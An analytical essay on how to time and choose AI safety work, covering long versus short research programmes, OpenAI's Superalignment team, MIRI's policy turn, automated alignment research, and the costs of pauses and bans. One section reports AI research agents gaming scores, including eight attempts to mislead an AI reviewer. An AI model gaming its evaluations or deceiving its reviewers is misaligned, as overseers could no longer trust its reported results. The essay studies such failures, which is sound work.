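Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. The long one takes 15 years and has a 60% chance of finding a way to make a superintelligence safe. The short one takes four years and has a 20% chance. Neither helps if superintelligence arrives before it finishes. Let S(t) be the chance that superintelligence has still not arrived after t years. The long programme is better when

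0.6 × S(15) > 0.2 × S(4)

In other words, of the futures in which the short programme has time to finish, more than a third must last another 11 years.

If the funder knew when superintelligence would arrive, the short programme would be better for any arrival between four and 15 years away, and the long one for anything later. Uncertainty about the date helps the long programme. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the long programme is better whenever that chance is below about 10% a year. At 10%, superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive within seven years, before the long programme is half finished. A funder who treated those seven years as a fixed date would reject the long programme as certain to finish too late, which is the first kind of rushed choice described above.

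Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates because experts disagree and most are themselves very unsure. His median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, with a 10% chance that it takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything, but gives a 24% chance that it comes after January 2037. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within five years.

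The next table applies these forecasts to the two programmes, treating each forecast as one of superintelligence. The chances at four and 15 years are estimates from the published points, and the last row is based on an assumed constant yearly chance.

| Forecast | Not arrived after 4 years | Not arrived after 15 years | Long programme succeeds in time | Short programme succeeds in time | Either succeeds in time if they share the money |
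|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 85% | 45% | 27% | 17% | 28% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 19% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Commenter | 57% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 11% | 13% |

Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, which many people would call short, the long programme does about as well as the short one.

The last column is based on the assumptions that each programme would keep 70% of its chance of success with half the money, and that the programmes succeed or fail independently. Splitting the money then gives a better chance of success than funding either programme alone, and helps most when the two are nearly equal. The gain comes from diminishing returns. If half the money gave a programme only half its chance, the funder would do better to put all the money into the stronger one.

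A funder whose money arrives each year could also run the programmes one after the other. On Ord's forecast, trying the short one first and starting the long one if it fails gives about a 37% chance of success in time, compared with about 30% for the opposite order. Starting with the short programme delays the long one by four years, but a quick success would make the long one unnecessary.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The commenter with the 50% forecast disagrees, because fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, the world would be in more danger if it happened, and systems like today's are easier to plan for. He adds that work aimed at an early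 arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at a late arrival does if AI comes early. In August 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he accepted some of these advantages, but he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects with quick results.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run many copies of it to do the rest. Computing power, which money can buy, would then make up for the shortage of expert time.

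In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as humans might have to supervise a superintelligence. The stronger model often did better than its supervisor, but usually not as well as it did with correct supervision. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

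The team lasted only ten months, so its fate is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It does show that a company can end a programme long before the deadline, a risk the worked example leaves out. Longer programmes are more exposed to this risk because they have more years in which to lose their funding or their leaders. A programme with a 5% chance of closing each year has an 81% chance of lasting four years and a 46% chance of lasting 15.

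### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had spent two decades on the kind of theory that Yudkowsky considered serial. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as the institute's new top priority. MIRI had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI research long enough to find a realistic way forward. By December, MIRI said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend that research, though it still supported some alignment research.

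MIRI was trying to postpone the deadline instead of choosing research that would fit it. In the worked example, using the commenter's forecast, a ten-year halt would raise the long programme's chance of finishing in time and succeeding from 7.5% to 30%, but the short programme's only from 11% to 20%. So people who think safety requires a long chain of research have the most to gain from a halt, and even a modest chance of getting one could justify the effort of seeking it.

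By the end of 2026 no government had agreed to such a halt. The planned US–Chinese talks and the AI employees' open letter were smaller steps, and it is hard to know how much MIRI contributed to either. The main loss from its decision is the theoretical work it no longer does. That loss is small if MIRI is right about how little time is left, but larger on a forecast like Ord's, where a 15-year programme started today would have almost an even chance of finishing in time.

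### Handing the research to AI systems

By 2026 AI companies were trying to automate alignment research, as the Superalignment team had planned. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented this as a possible way for alignment research to keep up with rapidly improving models. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with harmful requests.

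For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

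The best methods reduced all ten failures. They closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and also improved results on a test the agents had never tried to pass. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an agent from a human idea did not help. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a human.

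Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is the average of six people's proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck.

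The experiment is still good evidence that AI agents can do useful safety research quickly when they can test whether they have succeeded. It also complicates Yudkowsky's distinction. Trying a method, learning from the result and trying again is serial work, but the agents could do it many times in two days. A fast enough AI could fit a long chain of reasoning into a short time.

It can't do this if each step requires slow observation. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study it. They warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Yudkowsky feared something similar in 2013, but the cause he had in mind was slow mathematics rather than slow experiments.

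In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles the situation the companies are preparing for, in which today's AI aligns its successor. But the agent used the same audit to choose among its solutions, so the score probably overstates the improvement.

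### Whether a good score means a safer system

The case for working on existing systems is strongest when time is short. If superintelligence arrives in four years, it will probably have a lot in common with today's models, so focusing on them is less of a drawback, and an experiment can expose a mistake within days. Shane Legg's objection to early Friendliness research supports the same conclusion.

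But a deadline also favours whatever researchers can measure quickly. Chen and colleagues studied failures that already had public tests and left aside harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose work people can't judge, or how to elicit knowledge that a model's answers don't include. They note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

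The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, pursuing the score instead of the goal. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. The researchers reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

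Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar trouble in three case studies. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, which often gave readers wrong impressions. The agents also tended to misunderstand a task's purpose when a metric served as a proxy for it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could fail even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so a safety case could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then launch a dangerous system believing it was safe.

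Such errors could change the choice between the two programmes. On the commenter's forecast, the short programme is better only if its true chance of success is above 13%. If it appears to succeed 20% of the time, but more than about a third of those successes are false, the long programme is better. A false success also does more damage than an obvious failure, because it encourages people to launch. In Bostrom's timing models, the rate of safety progress is how fast the chance of catastrophe falls, which is not the same as how fast measured misbehaviour falls.

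Anthropic concluded from its earlier experiments that the main bottleneck is shifting from inventing and testing methods to designing good measures. That is a reason to spend part of a short programme on the measures. For example, researchers could train hidden faults into a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told about them can find them. They can do this in months with existing systems, and learn how far to trust the scores that other researchers are trying to improve.

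## How the argument can end in stasis

Better measures can help researchers judge how far to trust a safety result, but somebody still has to decide how safe is safe enough. Some people who began by wanting Friendly AI as soon as possible came to set a standard that perhaps nothing could meet. The result can be stasis, in which no project reaches safe superintelligence because people block the work, freeze it or never judge it good enough. People can cause stasis by demanding proof, refusing every risk, or starting a pause that nobody ends.

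### A bar that nothing can clear

Building a safe superintelligence is urgent because so much is at stake, but for the same reason a flawed one is unacceptable. If a single mistake would kill everyone, a project has reason to withhold any design it doubts and to want less careful projects to stop. A group that reasons this way can end up never building a superintelligence and opposing every other group that tries.

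The timing models give an idea of how long greater certainty takes. If a launch today carries a 50% risk and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, getting down to 1% takes 37 years, and every further tenfold cut takes another 22. If research removes only 2% a year, each tenfold cut takes 114 years. The risk never reaches zero, so requiring zero risk would mean never launching.

Ben Goertzel thought the Singularity Institute had made this mistake. The Institute had helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. By 2010 the Institute's sympathisers were telling him on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared building an AI without being completely sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that October in an essay that IEET reprinted. He attacked what he called the Institute's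 "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
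3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself so fast that people can't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved Friendly will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some empathy with it. He rejected the second because human values have changed greatly over history and seemed to him robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. On the fourth, he said nobody could yet estimate the odds, which would depend on features of the AI that people would discover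 by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel gave no numbers, but suppose a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of going badly if it does. The risk by this route is then 25%, which is enormous but not "highly likely", so he is right to reject the Scary Idea as he worded it. At that risk, with safety progress of 10% a year, the life-years formula from the timing models gives a wait of about 2.8 years at Bostrom's death rate and about 13 years at the real one. Refuting the claim that disaster is nearly certain therefore does not by itself show that people should go ahead.

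Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. It also needs a precise definition of safety, but people understand their values mostly through experience and feeling. He suspected that any AI able to run on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build.

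If he was right about proof, someone who accepted the Scary Idea could neither build advanced AI nor publish theories of how to build it, and would be waiting for a proof that might never come. He said this was why the Institute's researchers did no practical AI work. He wanted people to build early systems instead, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

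He also turned the cost of delay against the Institute. Many people die every day, he wrote, and advanced AI would surely help to cure them. He answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that avoiding beneficial AI over speculative worries meant "you're killing my grandma".

### What his critics answered

Goertzel's essay set off a long argument on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Some commenters defended the high bar. One wrote that nobody proposed discarding good plans over a small chance of failure. This commenter thought the target was so small that anything short of a proof left almost no chance of a good outcome. Another pointed out that Friendliness does not require absolute certainty.

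Others thought that the Institute's supporters had failed to account for time. One commenter described the danger as a U-shaped curve, in which too little rigour brings disaster and too much lets a less rigorous team finish first. Another thought a complete proof was infeasible because it would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself, but still wanted researchers to move towards one. This commenter complained that researchers at the time usually published everything and took no precautions.

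Much of the thread was about testing. Several programmers were astonished that anyone would hope to make complex software safe without running it. Others replied that a program able to improve itself might take off during the test. That objection is serious for a system close to takeoff but weak for the AI toddlers and robot maids Goertzel had in mind, so the two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of system.

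One commenter proposed a compromise in which a project would build AIs but isolate them and not let them rewrite themselves until someone had a proof of safety. A few dozen such AIs, slightly cleverer than any human, might find the proof in a year or so. The project would be slower than a reckless rival but faster than one that built nothing, so it would have a better chance of staying in the lead. The proposal resembles companies' current plans for automated alignment research. Another commenter asked how anyone would limit the AIs' intelligence, and nobody in the exchange had a firm answer.

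A participant imagined copying Yudkowsky's mind into a computer, making millions of copies that ran a thousand times faster than he did, and having them start improving themselves immediately. When asked why the copies should not first work out a provably safe AI, the participant cited the 150,000 deaths that would occur each day of delay and the possibility of less benevolent competitors.

Events since 2010 have supported Goertzel on method. AI improved over many years in public view, and researchers learned much from systems that were far from superintelligent. Nobody has proved any powerful AI safe. But his optimism about a hard takeoff remains untested, because it concerns systems that can improve themselves faster than people can study them. The Institute's demand for proof also stopped only those who accepted it. Others kept building, so demanding proof in a competitive field will probably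 stop only the most cautious people.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with points of agreement. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, wrote that he and Goertzel seemed to agree that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course in general. They therefore agreed on the cost of delay, but disagreed about whether building early systems would be informative or fatal.

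### The pull of a risk-free option

Yudkowsky himself warned against excessive caution in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He imagined two choices. One is certain to expose humanity to a 20% risk of extinction. The other has a 5% chance of avoiding extinction risk altogether and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk. The second choice carries a total risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, more than four times as much. But he thought people might still prefer it because only it offers any hope of avoiding all risk. Wishful thinking could then make even a hopeless way of avoiding the risk seem like it had a real chance of working.

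He blamed this on a human reluctance to accept that some risks are necessary. When people are told of a threat, he wrote, they run the other way, even if it kills them and turning aside by ten degrees would be safer. He applied the point to Joy's call for relinquishment, arguing that it might be possible to keep human cloning or genetically modified food out of everyday use, since a few secret projects would hardly change society, but that a single success with AI anywhere would defeat a ban. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he would believe in a worldwide ban on computing progress.

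The example applies to a ban only under certain conditions. Let *a* be the chance that the ban works, *q* the risk of extinction if it fails, and *p* the risk of going ahead without one. Trying for the ban is safer when

(1 − a) × q < p

| Risk of going ahead (*p*) | Risk if the ban fails (*q*) | Chance of success the ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
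| 20% | 15% | None |

In Yudkowsky's example, trying to escape a risk and failing is much worse than accepting it. He argued that a failed ban on AI might be similar, because outlawed research would pass to rogue states and fringe groups that cared less about Friendliness, and universities would stop spreading knowledge about safety. He also expected campaigners for a ban to have no plan for its failure.

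The last row shows that waiting can lower the risk even if a ban eventually collapses. People end up better off than if they had gone ahead at once, provided researchers use the time to make AI safer and careful projects keep their lead. So the example is a good objection to stopping work and hoping the danger goes away, but not to stopping the launch while continuing to work on safety.

Yudkowsky's present position is close to the third row. He and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so in their view a failed ban could not make matters much worse, and even a small chance of success is worth having. His old arithmetic now supports a policy he once rejected, because his estimate of *p* has risen so much.

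The case for refusing risk can also be mathematical. A commenter in the Goertzel thread described a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about extreme disasters such as runaway climate change. If people are unsure of the probabilities as well as the outcome, the expected loss can become infinite, which makes it impossible to compare costs with benefits. Weitzman concluded that the world should spend more on prevention. His critic Jim Manzi answered that by this reasoning people should spend everything they have on whichever danger they understand least. The same objection applies to AI. Uncertainty about superintelligence is no reason to give it up if people are also uncertain about pandemics and wars in a world without it.

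### How a pause can go wrong

A pause can fail even when the reasons for it are good. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, most of which involve bad timing, displacement, accumulated computing power, repression or a pause that becomes permanent. He gives no probabilities and calls his descriptions "the merest schematics". The history of other technologies offers some evidence about which of these failures to take seriously.

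Besides the danger of pausing too early, Bostrom worries that people may call for a pause, fail to get one and lose their credibility when no catastrophe follows. Something like this happened after an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading companies did, and there was no disaster. But this failure evidently did not discredit the idea for long. Three years later, more than 1,200 people had signed the statement by AI company employees, and the head of Anthropic was calling for slower progress.

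Displacement means that the work continues elsewhere, in secret or in less careful hands. A ban that exempts national security could also push AI towards military uses and away from public scrutiny. The historical evidence on displacement is mixed. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Human cloning has stayed rare or non-existent. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that researchers were announcing plans to clone a person, but nobody has credibly shown that they succeeded. The Soviet case is the more worrying precedent for AI, because a government might expect a great strategic advantage from biological weapons or superintelligence, while a cloned baby brings none. However, the largest AI data centres are easier to find than a germ laboratory, and Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check whether they were idle.

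That check becomes less useful as computers improve. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after ten years and $1 million after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much larger systems than before, with no experience of the stages in between. If the pause went on long enough, Bostrom notes, people might be able to run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control.

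Governments could prevent this by restricting chips and research into better algorithms as well as AI systems. But then they would have to watch many more people, and still more as the necessary hardware became cheaper. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Inspectors have monitored civilian nuclear material for decades without causing this, which is somewhat reassuring. But uranium is much easier to track than an idea for a better algorithm, so the nuclear precedent becomes less reassuring the longer a ban on AI lasts.

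Bostrom also lists harms that the campaign for a pause could cause. It might radicalise some supporters, convince governments that AI is a strategic prize, or lead companies to close ranks and push safety researchers aside. It could also result in rules that require a lot of paperwork without reducing any real danger. But he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign might bring more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

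### When a temporary halt becomes permanent

A temporary halt can end within months or be extended for years, as two moratoria in biology show. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the suspension with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger and kept only the riskiest experiments off limits. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially, which parliament had extended four times by 2021.

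The Swiss ban had an expiry date, so setting a date does not guarantee that a pause will end. Who made the decision may matter more. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to resume their experiments and had met to settle the conditions. Swiss politicians faced a public that had voted against GM crops and had little to gain from them. This fits Bostrom's view that a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it on practical grounds than if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence itself. But two cases can't establish a rule, and the pressure to end a pause would be much stronger if people believed that AI could cure their diseases.

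Bostrom suggests two ways people could postpone a launch indefinitely without ever deciding to. One is procrastination. A swimmer, for example, resolves to go in but balks at the cold water. A steady preference for the present would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Similarly, people might set a launch date, put it off when it arrives, and do the same with the next.

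The second route to stasis does not require such inconsistency. The people with the most influence over a launch may always be neither very old nor very ill, and so have good personal reasons to wait decades. By then, a new group of fairly healthy people may be in charge, with their own personal reasons to wait.

Under the timing formula, the second mechanism seems less powerful than it sounds. Suppose that the decision-makers always have a death rate of 0.4% a year, roughly that of a 50-year-old American, and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. They should launch when the risk reaches about 3%, which takes about 27 years. That is seven years longer than the population's average death rate would justify, but still finite. The delay becomes endless only if they procrastinate like the swimmer, or if safety research stalls while they keep expecting progress.

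How long a pause lasts also depends on who imposes it. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and the company pauses of 2026 were all short. A government can make a pause last longer. An effective international ban could last indefinitely, because AI development could not continue anywhere, and a ban that strong would be hard to end. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. He sees some promise in more limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

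### The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call on nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom describes their proposed treaty as unlimited in duration.

The breadth of the ban answers several of the objections above. A global ban leaves fewer places for the work to go, and limits on chips and algorithms keep computing power from building up. A treaty without military exemptions would also avoid driving the work into the armed forces. But the breadth makes the ban harder to enforce, and because it has no end date, it stays in force until governments agree to lift it.

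Yudkowsky and Soares want people to take "the time to do the job properly" rather than renounce superintelligence for good. They compare the present rush to jumping off a cliff to escape the discomfort of high altitude, instead of looking for another way down.

According to Bostrom, they also propose using the time to create genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence, who would help the world through the transition. In 2000 Yudkowsky expected people with brains modified in childhood to become useful after about thirty years. If a similar programme took thirty years from now, at least a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime. The proposal therefore includes a way to end the ban, but many people who support the ban would die before it ended.

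The main argument for accepting delay is that people can correct a long delay but not extinction. A society that has waited too long can still repeal its ban, as long as it survives and remains free to choose. This argument is powerful for anyone who cares about humanity's whole future, and it is why *Astronomical Waste* could accept long delays. It is much less comforting to someone who dies during the wait, because for them a ban that ends in a hundred years might as well be permanent.

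### When stasis would be the greater danger

Some people would not regard stasis as a loss, because they would be content for human beings to live and die much as they do now for thousands of years. Those who do want a safe superintelligence have to judge how high the risk of a permanent pause must be before launching at once is the better gamble.

The table gives the highest chance of a ten-year pause becoming permanent at which the pause is still better than an immediate launch. The calculation assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk in each year of the pause. For people alive today, it assumes 40 more years of life without superintelligence, 1,400 with a safe one, and a death rate of 0.78% a year during the pause. For humanity as a whole, it assumes a background hazard of 0.1% a year and counts permanent stasis as a loss as complete as extinction.

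| Risk of a launch today | For the people now alive | For humanity's whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause not worthwhile | 2% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 36% | 39% |
| 95% | 96% | 92% |

If the risk from AI is 95%, the pause is worth trying even if it will probably never end, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not need to show that their ban would be temporary. If the risk is 5%, even a small chance that the pause becomes permanent is a strong objection to it. People who disagree about stasis may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

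The two columns are similar, but "permanent" means something different in each. Suppose governments adopt a ban that has a 1% chance of repeal each year. At Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, which suits such a long period better, an average person alive today has a 71% chance of dying before repeal, while humanity has only a 9% chance of being destroyed before then.

If the starting risk is 50%, safety research continues at 10% a year under the ban, and repeal leads straight to a launch, the ban raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 50% to 87% compared with launching today. But it also cuts the life expectancy of people now alive from 700 years to about 380. They would gain from the ban only if the starting risk were above roughly 75%. A ten-year pause that reliably ended would give them about 1,080 years.

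Living people would lose far less by waiting if medicine greatly slowed ageing during the ban. Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying, they could still have reason to launch eventually, because life afterwards might be much better.

Judged by its effect on humanity's whole future, a ban at a 50% starting risk becomes worse than an immediate launch only when the yearly chance of repeal falls to about the yearly chance of destruction. If the yearly chance of destruction is 0.1%, the ban would have to be entrenched enough to last a thousand years on average. If it is only 0.003%, the chance of repeal would have to be about thirty times smaller. Ordinary politics rarely preserves any law for that long, but a regime that nobody could overthrow might. On the impersonal view, how governments enforce a ban matters more than how many decades it lasts, because people need to remain free to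 end it.
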